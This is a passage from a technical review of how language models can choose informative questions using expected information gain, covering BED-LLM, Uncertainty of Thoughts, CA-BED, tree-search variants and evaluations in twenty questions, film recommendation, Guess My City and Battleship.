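Separate requests for one candidate at a time would produce far less variety. In an example from Rainforth's (2026) talk on the method, *Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design*, a model was told only that the hidden person was known for contributions to the arts and not to science. In 200 separate guesses it named six people, and 93 of the guesses were Vincent van Gogh. The distribution of guesses has an entropy of 2.0 bits, the same as a uniform choice among four people, although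 thousands of artists would fit the description.

BED-LLM then discards candidates that contradict earlier answers. For each candidate, the model predicts the answer to every question already asked, and the system removes the candidate if any answer it received has a predicted probability below 0.2. Candidates from the previous turn stay on the list if they fit the latest answer. The system removes duplicates, gives every remaining candidate the same probability, and repeats the sampling up to three times if fewer than 15 candidates remain.

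This filter only approximates Bayes' rule. In the dinner example with errors, a guest with profile A says no with probability 0.1. That is below the threshold, so a single mistaken no would remove A for the rest of the conversation, whereas Bayes' rule would leave it a probability of 0.1. The filter would also give the same weight to a candidate under which the observed answer had a probability of 0.25 as to one under which it had a probability of 0.99. Choudhury and colleagues accept the approximation because full Bayesian updating would take far too many model calls, and because the model's starting probabilities are too concentrated on a few candidates to be worth updating exactly. *CA-BED*, a related method for conversations in which replies may be ambiguous or partial, represents uncertainty as a continuous quantity.

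BED-LLM gives the language model the list of candidates and asks for 15 questions that would divide the list into roughly equal parts. This can tie the questions too closely to the candidates on the list, but it worked well for animals and famous people. BED-LLM then needs the probabilities of the possible answers for every combination of candidate and question. For instance, it tells the language model that the person is Hugh Laurie, asks whether this person is European, and reads off the probability of each answer.

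The prompt for this prediction leaves out the earlier conversation. If the target determines how a person would answer, the conversation adds no information and may distort the prediction. Choudhury and colleagues tested a version that included it, and the success rate fell in 13 of 15 comparisons, in one case from 84% to 70%. They would include the conversation when the target captures only part of what the earlier answers revealed, such as when the target is whether a claim is true.

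The system estimates the EIG of all 15 questions, asks the one with the highest estimate, adds the answer to the record and repeats the process. It guesses when only one candidate remains or when naming a candidate has the highest score. A wrong guess uses up one of the twenty questions.

### The estimate

BED-LLM uses the answer-side formula for EIG, with an average over the sampled hypotheses in place of the full belief. If there are N of them, the predicted probability of an answer is

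P̂(answer) = 1/N × sum over sampled hypotheses of P(answer | hypothesis)

and the estimate is

EIG ≈ H(P̂) − 1/N × sum over sampled hypotheses of H(answer | hypothesis)

The factor 1/N appears because every hypothesis on the filtered list has the same probability. H(P̂) is the predictive entropy, which is high if the hypotheses predict different answers, but also if each hypothesis leaves the answer uncertain. The subtracted term measures how uncertain the answer is under each hypothesis, averaged over the list. Subtracting it leaves the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between hypotheses, which is the only part that can help to tell them apart.

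The table works through two questions with four sampled hypotheses. The probabilities of a yes are invented.

| Question | Hugh Laurie | Banksy | Elvis Presley | Barack Obama | Predictive entropy | Average uncertainty | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person European? | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Is this person an artist? | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

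Both questions have a predictive entropy of almost exactly 1 bit. The one about artists has only slightly more than half the expected information gain of the other, because it's unclear whether an actor or a singer counts as an artist.

A simpler estimator would draw one answer for each hypothesis and count the results. For Laurie and Presley, the answer to the artist question would then be a coin toss, so the score would vary by chance. BED-LLM avoids this extra noise by averaging over every possible answer, weighted by its probability, which statisticians call Rao–Blackwellisation. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word before it produces one, so a single call gives the probabilities of both yes and no, provided the software exposes them.

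Choudhury and colleagues advise against replacing P̂ with the language model's direct prediction of the answer, made from the conversation without any hypothesis. The two terms in the score would then come from different sets of beliefs, and their difference might not be an information gain. Suppose the model, asked directly, gave a probability of 0.95 that the hidden person is an artist. The predictive entropy would be 0.29 bits and the score for the artist question would be 0.29 − 0.57 = −0.28, although EIG can never be negative.

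### Predicting hypotheses from answers

The same problem affects a larger choice in the design of these systems. A system can sample hypotheses and predict the answer under each, as BED-LLM does. It can also work in the opposite direction, predicting the answer first and then the hypothesis that this answer would suggest. Choudhury and colleagues call these the prior–likelihood pairing and the data–estimation pairing. For an exact Bayesian the direction makes no difference, because

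P(hypothesis) × P(answer | hypothesis) = P(answer) × P(hypothesis | answer)

In a language model, each of the four factors is the response to a separate prompt, so the two products need not match. Suppose a model gives profile A a probability of 1/2 and gives a probability of 0.9 that a guest will answer "Do you eat everything?" correctly. Calculating from hypotheses to answers gives an expected gain of 0.53 bits about whether the guest is A. But if the same model gives A a probability of 0.99 after a yes and 0.01 after a no, calculating from answers to hypotheses gives 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits. The second score is much higher than the model's own answer probabilities justify, because the probability of A changes too much after the imagined answer.

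Choudhury and colleagues recommend choosing the direction according to which uncertainty the model can express well. Either way, the system only has to sample from the unconditional factor, P(hypothesis) or P(answer). It has to compute an entropy for the conditional factor, so it needs sensible probabilities for everything that factor ranges over. This is manageable for two or five possible answers. But a hypothesis written as a paragraph about someone's taste in films can take countless forms, many with the same meaning, and the probability a model gives to one exact wording is a poor guide to its uncertainty about the content. Rainforth concludes that a system can do without good uncertainty estimates over hypotheses if it has good ones over answers.

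Starting with answers and working back to hypotheses makes more sense when the target is simple and the replies are long free text, or when a separate simulator can supply realistic replies. But another drawback is that the belief held before the question becomes an average over imagined answers, so it can change with the question being considered. An assistant's belief about a dinner guest, for example, shouldn't depend on what it is thinking of asking.

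The score should also match how the system will revise its belief. If the system puts the answer into the prompt and lets the language model draw its own conclusions, predicting hypotheses from answers describes that revision more accurately. BED-LLM's sampling and filtering fall between this approach and Bayes' rule. Choudhury and colleagues expect them to be closer to Bayes' rule, because the filter often removes a large share of the candidates the model proposes, and the surviving candidates carry over from turn to turn.

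### Results in twenty questions

They tested BED-LLM on three sets of 100 targets: animals, celebrities and things, which included plants, professions and mythical creatures. The questioner was given the category but not the list of targets. A second language model was given the target and answered each question without access to the rest of the conversation. A game counted as a success if the questioner's best guess at the end exactly matched the target's name or a listed alternative.

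GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Large and Qwen2.5-72B each played as questioner. The table gives the success rates for GPT-4o, in per cent. The first two methods are baselines that use no list of hypotheses. The even splitting method treats answers as certain and picks the question that divides the hypotheses most equally. Each of the four methods below it changes only one part of BED-LLM.

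| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Prompting with written reasoning | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Even splitting | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| Predictive entropy in place of EIG | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| Hypotheses predicted from answers | 70 | 55 | 26 |
| Unfiltered beliefs | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| Model picks the question by judgement | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Full BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |

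The full method had the highest success rate in all 18 combinations of model and set, beating plain prompting by an average of 40 percentage points. Its lead was smallest for the smaller Llama on the set of things, where success rose from 10% to 26%. A weak model can still ask poor questions or fail to think of the target, even with a good selection rule.

Most of the experiments address whether the subtracted term is worth including. The cleanest comparison is with predictive entropy, since both methods use the same filter and answer model. On animals, GPT-4o reached 93% with the full score and 88% with predictive entropy, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 targets (the standard errors are about 3 points). But the full score did better in all 18 combinations, by an average of 13 points. The average gain was 20 points for celebrities and about 10 for each of the other sets,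 possibly because questions about people are more often ambiguous than questions about animals.

Predictive entropy did only about 2 points better on average than even splitting, so modeling the uncertainty in answers helped little when the system didn't also subtract it.

The filter mattered even more. Without it, GPT-4o found only 25% of the animals, fewer than with plain prompting. Results were also worse than with plain prompting in 11 of the 18 combinations overall, so choosing questions by an information gain computed from a bad belief was often worse than not calculating it at all. However, each final guess depends on the questioner's belief, and the prompting baselines had no filter to remove guesses that contradicted the answers. Some of BED-LLM's lead over them may therefore come from better final guesses rather than better questions.

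GPT-4o did between 23 and 38 points worse when the direction of prediction was reversed. In the "things" category, the reversed method again did worse than plain prompting. This fits the argument about uncertainty over hypotheses, but the reversed method also lacked BED-LLM's more varied and filtered list of hypotheses, so the direction may not explain the whole drop.

In the variant without the explicit calculation, the model saw the same kind of candidate questions as the full method and chose the one it thought most informative. GPT-4o fell from 93% to 70% on animals and from 86% to 50% on celebrities. Good candidates were therefore not enough on their own, and the calculation also helped. It may help newer models less. All six models in the test date from 2024, and none writes out long reasoning before it answers. Such reasoning made a large difference when Filbry and colleagues tested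 how well models revise beliefs.

Choudhury and colleagues also let Qwen2.5-72B continue to 50 questions. BED-LLM stayed ahead at every turn, but its lead shrank as the other methods solved the easier cases. Choosing questions well mainly reduces the number needed, which matters more when the questioner can ask only a few.

### Results with film preferences

Their other test is closer to what an assistant does. They took the ratings of 200 real users from MovieLens, a film-rating dataset, and had OpenAI's o3 model turn each user's ratings into a paragraph about their taste. A language model then played the person described. The questioner could ask five multiple-choice questions, and after each answer it recommended ten films. The model playing the person rated each film from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the paragraph.

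The target here was the paragraph itself, so BED-LLM's hypotheses were paragraphs too. One that Rainforth shows describes someone who loves fast-paced thrillers with clever twists and memorable villains, and dislikes predictable plots, poorly developed heroes and subtitles. Much of this would fit almost anyone. Most people would say they dislike predictable plots, for example, so knowing that the person dislikes subtitles helps more in predicting an answer.

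BED-LLM's recommendations received higher ratings than those from plain prompting or from questions chosen by predictive entropy. The gains were smaller than in twenty questions, partly because plain prompting already did fairly well. Predictive entropy was no better than plain prompting, as the ice cream example would suggest.

In some runs, Choudhury and colleagues used different models as questioner and answerer, with Qwen2.5-72B questioning GPT-4o-mini and the reverse. These runs are important because a questioner that talks to a copy of itself can predict the answers unrealistically well. BED-LLM's advantage was clearest in these mixed pairs, and it persisted in twenty questions when the models differed. The method evidently doesn't need an exact copy of the answerer, although two language models may resemble each other more than either resembles a real person.

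The ratings of the recommendations are weaker evidence than the success rates in the guessing game. The model that answered the questions also judged the recommendations, using a one-paragraph profile that another model had written. The experiment didn't check whether the MovieLens users had liked the films, even though their real ratings were the starting point. It shows that better-chosen questions helped the questioning model recommend films that the answering model judged to fit the profile.

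### Multiple choice, sampling error and computing cost

All of BED-LLM's questions have a fixed set of answers. In the film test, the options were the letters A to E, with E always meaning "none of the above", and the answer model assigned a probability to each letter. With five options, a question's expected gain is at most log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, more than twice the limit for a yes/no question. But the person can't answer "I like horror, but only old films" unless that is one of the options. Open-ended questions worked well with GPT-4 in OPEN's news experiment, which suggests that fixed options may leave out useful information.

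Free-text answers would make the answer model much harder to use, because replies such as "yes", "mostly" and "I suppose so" differ in wording but overlap in meaning. A system could group them by meaning, as CLAIM does with whole responses, but it would need more model calls and a reliable way to decide which replies are close enough in meaning to group.

Sampling adds a different kind of error. Suppose half of all possible hypotheses predict a yes to a question and half predict a no. If a system draws five hypotheses independently, all five will agree one time in 16, and an excellent question will appear to provide no information. With 15 hypotheses, the chance is one in 16,384. BED-LLM prompts for varied lists, which should reduce the risk, but the target in the film test was only five profiles.

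The system only has to find the best question, so inaccurate estimates are good enough if they rank the questions correctly. Choudhury and colleagues checked this at the fifth turn of a game in which the target was the actress Saoirse Ronan. Five candidate questions ranked the same with 10 hypotheses as with 85. This check covers only one turn of one game, and sampling more hypotheses can't correct a model that keeps proposing the wrong kind of person.

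With 15 hypotheses and 15 questions, the method requires 225 answer predictions per turn, or 4,500 in a 20-question game, in addition to the calls for sampling and filtering. With Qwen2.5-72B, the full method took about two and a half hours to play the 100 animal games, compared with 26 minutes for plain prompting. Choosing questions by even splitting or predictive entropy took about as long as the full method. Subtracting the second term adds almost no computation because it reuses the same answer probabilities, so there is little reason to leave it out.

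Predicting hypotheses from answers took over 41 hours, because the system had to sample new hypotheses for every possible answer to every candidate question, then compute the probability of each hypothesis's full text under every answer. Choudhury and colleagues considered this approach unworkable for film profiles, which were a paragraph long, and didn't run it on them. Letting the model pick from the candidates by judgement took only 45 minutes and found 61% of the animals, compared with 45% for plain prompting and 95% for the full method.

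BED-LLM has to compute EIG again at every turn of every conversation. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* proposes computing it only during training, by teaching a model to imitate a program that calculates EIG. The trained model then asks its questions without the calculation, but the ability did not carry over to a task that the researchers left out of training. BED-LLM needs no training examples and can start on a new subject immediately.

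Another way to train the model is to reward it for informative questions. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, used EIG as the reward and more than doubled a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate at twenty questions. They derived the answer probabilities in the reward from the same model that asks the questions. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) constructs the belief and answer model for training separately from the questioner, so training cannot raise the score by changing the predictions instead of the questions. It also rewards the information gained over several steps, whereas BED-LLM scores only the next question.

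## Planning several questions ahead

A one-step (also called greedy or myopic) rule such as BED-LLM's does not account for how a question could make later questions more informative, so it can fail when two answers are informative only in combination.

### Two friends and one order

Ana and Ben are sharing a meal, and each wants either pizza or curry. Their wishes are independent and each dish is equally likely. The assistant only needs to know whether they want the same thing, so the target has two values, "same" and "different", and an entropy of 1 bit. The assistant can ask two questions.

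If Ana says pizza, the chance that Ben wants pizza too is still 1/2. Asking only Ana therefore gains 0 bits, as does asking only Ben. The two answers together show whether they want the same dish, which gains 1 bit. The assistant could also ask Ana whether she and Ben usually agree about food. Suppose her answer is right about tonight 80% of the time and doesn't indicate which dish either of them wants. An 80/20 split has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so this vague question gains 0.28 bits.

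| Question | EIG if asked first | EIG after Ana names her dish | EIG after the vague question |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does Ana want? | 0 | – | 0 |
| What does Ben want? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Do you two usually agree? | 0.28 | 0.28 | – |

The one-step rule picks the vague question because it scores 0.28 bits and each dish question scores 0. Both dish questions still score 0 after that, since learning either dish alone leaves the 80/20 split unchanged. The assistant ends with 0.28 bits. A planner that compares pairs of questions asks Ana, then Ben, and ends with 1 bit. Allowing more questions might not help the one-step rule, because a system that stops when no question scores above 0 would stop after the vague question.

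*A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) describes the same weakness for sequences of measurements in general. Accepting a smaller gain early on can allow larger gains later, but a greedy rule always picks the largest immediate gain.

### When one step is nearly enough

The example fails because of how the answers relate to each other. For someone who already knows that Ana and Ben want the same thing, Ana's answer gives away Ben's. Suppose instead that earlier answers are no help in predicting later ones once the target is known. Call the target T and the two answers Y₁ and Y₂. The expected gain from the second question, after the first, is then

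H(Y₂ | Y₁) − H(Y₂ | T, Y₁) = H(Y₂ | Y₁) − H(Y₂ | T)

H(Y₂ | Y₁) can't exceed H(Y₂), so the second question's expected gain is at most H(Y₂) − H(Y₂ | T), its expected gain if asked first. Averaged over the answers to the first question, asking a question second therefore can't make it more informative. If two questions each have zero expected gain when asked alone, asking both also has zero expected gain.

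Mathematicians call this kind of diminishing returns *submodularity*. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) uses it to show that picking observations one at a time, each for its own information gain, gives at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the gain of the best set of the same size.

That result applies to sets of questions fixed in advance, but in a conversation each question can depend on the answers so far. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extended the idea to this case. They show that the one-step rule gets at least 63% of the benefit of the best adaptive plan with the same number of questions if two conditions hold. The first is that the expected benefit of any remaining question never rises as answers come in, whatever those answers are. The second is that extra answers never reduce the total benefit. They also show that without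 the first condition, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient method can guarantee a result close to the best plan's on some problems.

The benefit that they prove this for is the share of probability that the answers rule out, not the number of bits. For yes/no questions with certain answers the two agree about what to ask next, since both are highest for the most even split. This rule is called generalised binary search. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, give a bound on how many questions it needs to identify the target:

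average number needed ≤ (ln(1/p_min) + 1) × average number for the best plan

Here p_min is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. For the four dinner profiles it is 1/8, so the multiple is 3.08. The best plan averages 1.75 questions, so the bound allows the one-step rule an average of 5.4. The rule actually matches the best plan, and three questions always suffice. The guarantee is loose, but guaranteeing a multiple that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of hypotheses is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm can do it. The exact multiple is also a little uncertain, because Golovin and colleagues take it from a general theorem of Golovin and Krause, and the current version of that theorem gives only the square of a logarithmic factor for the general problem.

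The bound assumes a complete list of hypotheses, correct starting probabilities and a fixed pool of questions. It also assumes that each hypothesis determines the answer to every question, and that no two hypotheses give the same answers to every question. Most of these assumptions fail in conversations about preferences. The bound also assumes that the questioner wants to know exactly which hypothesis is true, which doesn't hold for the two friends.

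If the assistant's target were the pair of dishes, asking Ana would gain 1 bit, asking Ben would gain another, and the one-step rule would succeed. But aiming to learn everything can waste questions. Suppose a guest has exactly one of 20 equally likely allergies, each question tests for one, and the assistant only needs to know whether it is nuts, which it can learn by asking one question. A rule that aims to identify the allergy scores all 20 questions equally at the start, so it could leave nuts until last and need about ten questions on average. Golovin and colleagues use an example of this form. They also construct cases where measuring information only about what matters, as in the two-friends example, takes vastly more questions than the best plan.

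Unreliable answers create the same difficulty. One can treat a hypothesis whose answers may contain errors as a group of error-free hypotheses, one for each pattern of errors. The questioner then only needs to identify the right group.

Their remedy, called EC², weights each pair of hypotheses that lead to different conclusions by the product of their probabilities. It then picks the question expected to break up the most weight, where a pair is broken up if at least one of its members is ruled out. Ana and Ben have four possible combinations of dishes, which form four pairs of one "same" and one "different". Ana's answer breaks up three of the four, so asking her scores well despite gaining 0 bits. The vague question scores slightly higher (84% of the weight against 75%), so EC² would choose it first, then question both friends and reach certainty after three questions. With only two questions,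 it would do no better than EIG. Its guarantee covers the number of questions needed to finish, which is on average at most 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the best plan's average.

### Uncertainty of Thoughts

The more direct solution is to simulate the conversation several questions ahead. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method, called UoT, for language models. The model proposes three candidate questions and, for each one, sorts the remaining possible targets by whether the answer would be yes or no. It then proposes three follow-up questions for each answer and sorts again, continuing to a depth of three questions.

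Every simulated question receives a reward:

R = (p × log₂(1/p) + q × log₂(1/q)) / (1 + |p − q| / λ)

Here p and q are the probabilities of yes and no, and λ is 0.4. The numerator is the EIG of a question with noise-free answers. The denominator lowers the score of uneven splits, because Hu and colleagues found that plain EIG didn't separate good questions from mediocre ones sharply enough. An even split still scores 1, but the score of a split of 1/4 to 3/4 drops from 0.81 to 0.36.

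The penalty can't change the ranking of single questions, since both scores rise as the split gets more even, but it can change the ranking of plans with several questions. Two successive splits of 3/8 to 5/8 gain 1.91 bits in total, while an even split followed by a split of 1/4 to 3/4 gains 1.81. The penalised totals are 1.17 and 1.36, so UoT ranks the second plan higher even though it gains less information. This seems to matter little in practice. With GPT-3.5, the penalised reward and plain EIG gave success rates within three percentage points of each other on all five test sets.

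UoT adds up the rewards along every path through the tree and then works backwards. It averages the two branches at each answer, weighted by their probabilities, and takes a plain average of the available follow-ups at each choice of question. Of the possible first questions, it asks the one with the highest value.

Taking a plain average of the follow-ups' values is odd, because the questioner will not choose its follow-up at random. In the two-friends example (scored here in bits), the questioner who asks Ana first can then ask Ben, worth 1 bit, or the vague question, worth 0.28. The average is 0.64, which is higher than the 0.28 for opening with the vague question. But if the model also proposed three irrelevant follow-ups, the average would fall to 0.26 and UoT would open with the vague question. Using the value of the best follow-up instead of the average avoids this problem.

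In Hu and colleagues' tests, averaging the values of possible follow-up questions worked better than taking the highest value. GPT-4 found 71% of targets in twenty questions with averaging and 64% with the maximum, and averaging also did better in both medical sets and in troubleshooting. They attribute this to a more balanced view of the possible paths. Another possible reason is that the values are only estimates, so the highest one is often an overestimate, and the model may not propose the same follow-up when the time comes.

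The main results cover two sets of targets for twenty questions, two simplified medical diagnosis tasks, and troubleshooting for cars and laptops. When GPT-4 was given the list of possible targets, UoT raised its success rate over plain prompting from 51% to 71% in twenty questions with 111 common items, and from 44% to 67% in troubleshooting with 153 faults. Across five models and all the tasks, the average relative improvement was 38%. The gains were smaller when GPT-4 had to come up with the possible targets itself, for example from 49% to 55% on the common items.

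Much of the benefit seems to come from the reward. Hu and colleagues compared UoT with a tree search in which the model rates its own questions, giving that search an extra level of depth so both used about 9,000 tokens. UoT solved 92.5% of the medical cases, and the other search solved 86.7%. They report that UoT did well even at a depth of one and improved gradually up to three, where they stopped because of the cost.

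UoT's main weakness is that a single answer can permanently eliminate a target. GPT-4 also answered the questions, and human checkers judged 93.7% of its answers in the game of twenty questions to be correct. If the errors were independent, about half of all ten-answer conversations would contain at least one. Some of these errors would do no harm because GPT-4 may make the same mistake when it sorts the targets, but this wouldn't protect against a human answerer's errors. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that having no fever doesn't rule out COVID-19, and suggest Bayesian updating as the solution.

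### Searching less and reusing the tree

With three questions at each point and two possible answers, a tree of depth three contains 3 + 18 + 108 = 129 questions. *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* (Chopra and Shah, 2025) keeps UoT's reward but explores only part of the tree. The search makes ten passes per turn. In each pass, it picks a question that has scored well or has rarely been tried, simulates a random continuation up to three questions deep, and uses the result to update the values of the questions along the path.

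Their system also stores the tree and reuses it for later cases. When a conversation succeeds, the questions that led to the target get a bonus in later cases with similar opening descriptions. Early questions get the largest bonus because they are the most likely to suit other cases.

In the troubleshooting task with GPT-4o, UoT needed 42 calls per conversation to generate questions and found 59% of the faults. The partial search needed 4 calls and found 75%. With the bonus, it needed 3 and found 73%. It asked roughly two more questions than UoT in successful conversations. The reduction in calls depends on having many cases from one domain, since a single conversation has no trees from other conversations to reuse.

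The bonus helped most when many cases shared the same answer. In a medical set with 104 patients and only five diseases, it raised GPT-4o's success rate from 88% to 99%. In the troubleshooting set, which has 153 cases and 153 different faults, it raised Llama 3.3's success rate by 5 points and Mixtral's by 1, but lowered GPT-4o's by 2. The system also learned from the test cases as it went through them, which the version of UoT in the comparison could not do.

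Telling the questioner the full list of possible faults at the start of the conversation was a much simpler change, and it made a larger difference than either addition. In Chopra and Shah's tests with Llama 3.3, this change alone raised UoT from 35% to 61% in troubleshooting and their own system from 40% to 68%.

### Keeping graded beliefs in the tree

*CA-BED* replaces elimination with Bayesian updating. The language model states the probability of each answer under each hypothesis as a number in its reply, and the program then softens these numbers:

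P′(answer | hypothesis) = ε × P(answer | hypothesis) + (1 − ε)

With ε at 0.7, a hypothesis that supposedly rules out the observed answer has its weight multiplied by 0.3 instead of zero. In the dinner example, UoT would eliminate profile A if the guest said no to "Do you eat everything?" With ε at 0.7, A instead falls from 50% to 23% and can recover if later answers support it. The conversation ends when one hypothesis reaches 80% or the questions run out.

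The value of a path is the drop in entropy from the start of the conversation to the end of the path. Like UoT, CA-BED weights the possible answers by their probability, but it takes the value of the best follow-up question instead of the average, on the grounds that the questioner would never pursue a worse one. With three questions and two answers at each step, the number of branches grows as (3 × 2) to the power of the depth. The probability of an answer depends only on the question and the hypothesis, so the program can store each probability and reuse it whenever the same question recurs in the tree.

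The tests used 111 targets in twenty questions and 100 murder mysteries, each with five suspects to interrogate. DeepSeek-V3.2 generated both the questions and the answers. CA-BED identified 83% of the targets and 46% of the murderers, compared with 58% and 28% for plain prompting. Comparing CA-BED with a version of UoT that also softens its probabilities, at the same tree width and depth, is more revealing.

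| Method | Targets found (%) | Questions asked | Murderers found (%) | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UoT, answers treated as certain | 60 | 7.2 | 29 | 2.7 |
| UoT, softened, stops at 80% | 90 | 12.8 | 33 | 5.3 |
| UoT, softened, no early stop | 89 | 19.8 | 41 | 10.0 |
| CA-BED | 83 | 12.8 | 46 | 7.9 |

In twenty questions, softening UoT to allow for errors raised its score by 30 points and put it ahead of CA-BED, although the margin could be due to chance. The rest of CA-BED's method added nothing in that game. CA-BED did better on the murder mysteries, where evidence rarely points clearly to one suspect. Part of that lead may come from asking more questions, since UoT reached 41% when it used all ten questions. With two other models as questioner, CA-BED was 4 and 7 points ahead of softened UoT in twenty questions, so it may have a small advantage overall.

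When the system could plan multiple-choice questions, its success rate in twenty questions rose to 89% and the average conversation shortened to 8.8 questions. In the murder mysteries, its success rate fell to 38%, apparently because the model couldn't write mutually exclusive options.

Another result makes it harder to credit the gains to better questions. Given the finished transcripts, a stronger reasoning model correctly identified the culprit in 95% of the murder mysteries from plain prompting and 43% of those from CA-BED. *CA-BED* suggests that plain prompting often tests a specific guess directly, which makes the solution easy to identify from the transcript. If so, much of plain prompting's shortfall came from failing to draw the right conclusion from the information it had gathered. It is also unclear whether CA-BED shortens conversations, because the paper's conference abstract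 reports that they were about 10% shorter than with plain prompting, while the full paper reports 1.8 more questions on average.

### Depth against a better one-step score

None of these experiments compares lookahead with a good one-step score while holding everything else fixed. Chopra and Shah change how the tree is searched, and the CA-BED experiments change the beliefs used in the search but keep its depth constant. Hu and colleagues vary the depth, but with a reward that treats every answer as certain. None of them tests BED-LLM's score, which subtracts a term for unreliable answers, at depths of one, two and three with the same candidate questions. On present evidence, better beliefs improve results more than extra depth does. Softening the probabilities took UoT from 60% to 90% without looking further ahead, while Hu and colleagues describe only a gradual rise from extra depth.

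Planning can also add little in twenty questions. A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit, so if the one-step rule keeps finding questions that gain 0.9 bits, even a perfect plan could gain at most 11% more from the same number of questions. Planning can help more when few questions split the possibilities well or when questions complement each other.

The murder mysteries should be a better test, because a suspect's alibi for nine o'clock may be useless until a witness has fixed the time of death. But CA-BED assumes that the answers are independent of each other once the murderer is known. Under that assumption, an earlier answer can't make a later question more informative on average, so the tree can't represent how knowing the time of death makes the alibi useful. A planner can't exploit such combinations without a model of them, and searching more deeply in a tree that lacks one mostly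 adds computation.

Each additional level of planning multiplies the number of simulated questions by about six. The same computation could be used to consider more candidates for the next question or to test them against more hypotheses. The model that Hartmann and colleagues trained on an EIG reward needs no search and is more than 25 times cheaper to run than BED-LLM.

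## Scoring language models in guessing games

Most of the systems described so far use EIG to choose questions. Researchers also use information gain to grade the questions a language model asks on its own, as psychologists did earlier with children. A win rate alone can't distinguish a model that asks poor questions from one that misuses good answers, and it doesn't show where a game went wrong.

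*ChatGPT's Information Seeking Strategy* (Bertolazzi, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of how GPT-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, plays twenty questions. The researchers computed the EIG of its questions from a graph of the possible targets. The model did better when they guided it to keep track of its beliefs, which suggests that it had been choosing its questions poorly. The study covered only one model and didn't test whether written reasoning helps.

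### Gain per turn and total gain

Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, compared several models with and without reasoning in the game Guess My City. The questioner has up to 30 turns to identify a secret city, one of the world's 40 most populous, from a second model's answers. After each answer, a third model, the Pruner, removes the cities that the answer rules out. Each turn's score is its realised gain, so a turn that cuts the list from 40 cities to 20 scores 1 bit.

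Each questioner played 120 games under each of two conditions, three for every city. In one condition, it saw the dialogue and the Pruner's current list of possible cities. In the other, it saw only the dialogue and had to work out which cities were still possible. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, always played the answerer and the Pruner.

| Questioner | Reasoning | Wins, dialogue only | Bits per turn | Total bits | Wins, list shown | Bits per turn, list shown |
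|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 81% | 0.35 | 5.21 | 100% | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 8% | 0.17 | 4.95 | 77% | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 94% | 0.41 | 5.32 | 100% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-30B | no | 10% | 0.14 | 3.81 | 100% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-30B | yes | 93% | 0.42 | 5.11 | 100% | 0.78 |

(The two Qwen3-30B rows are separate versions of the model, one of them trained to reason.)

Given only the dialogue, Qwen3-8B won 94% of its games with reasoning on and 8% with it off. The gap may be due more to Qwen than to reasoning in general, since Llama won 81% of its games without reasoning.

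The total bits column can't rank models that win, because finding the city removes all the initial uncertainty. Every won game therefore totals log₂ 40 = 5.32 bits, whether it took 7 turns or 29. The column doesn't identify the losing models very well either. Qwen3-8B without reasoning lost 92% of its games but still averaged 4.95 bits, or 93% of the maximum, because the Pruner eliminated the cities. If only one city on the list is in Nigeria, a yes to "Is it in Nigeria?" cuts the Pruner's list to one city and brings the total to 5.32 bits, but the questioner still has to name Lagos.

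Showing the questioner the list of remaining cities tests this explanation directly. With the list, the version of Qwen3-30B that doesn't reason won 100% of its games, up from 10%, at 0.70 bits a turn. It could evidently ask good questions when it knew which cities remained, and most of its trouble came from keeping track of them.

Gain per turn is more useful, but in a won game it is 5.32 divided by the number of turns, so it depends only on the length of the game. It adds information mainly when games are lost, because then it shows whether the questions were still narrowing the list of cities. The best possible strategy would take 5.8 turns on average, including the turn that names the city. Qwen3-30B with reasoning took 7.1 when it could see the list.

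Luck also affects the score, because it is based on the information a question actually gains. Naming one of the 40 cities on the first turn has an EIG of 0.17 bits, but a correct guess scores the full 5.32 bits. This luck mostly averages out over 120 games, but it matters more in a second analysis. Pedrozo and colleagues extracted every question that the reasoning models had considered before asking one, and computed how much information each would have gained. Given only the dialogue, Qwen3-8B considered an average of 9.7 questions a turn and asked the best of them 19% of the time. The questions it asked gained 0.41 bits on average, while the best ones would have gained 0.94.

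This is weak evidence of poor judgement, because "best" here means best given the true city. With the list shown, the best questions that Qwen3-30B considered would have gained 1.40 bits on average, more than any yes/no question can be expected to gain. Ranking the candidates by EIG would have been a fairer test.

### A ceiling and a human standard

A figure such as 0.41 bits is hard to judge on its own. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) compared models with people and a theoretical maximum. In their cooperative version of Battleship, a Captain has 40 shots to sink four ships hidden on an 8×8 grid. The Captain can also ask a Spotter, who sees the whole board, up to 15 yes/no questions. In the study, 42 people played 126 games in pairs.

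There are about a billion possible boards, so the program that computes EIG works with a weighted sample of them. A language model translates each question, such as "Is there a horizontal ship in row A?", into a few lines of Python, and the program runs this code on every sampled board. If boards with a combined probability of p return a yes, then

EIG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

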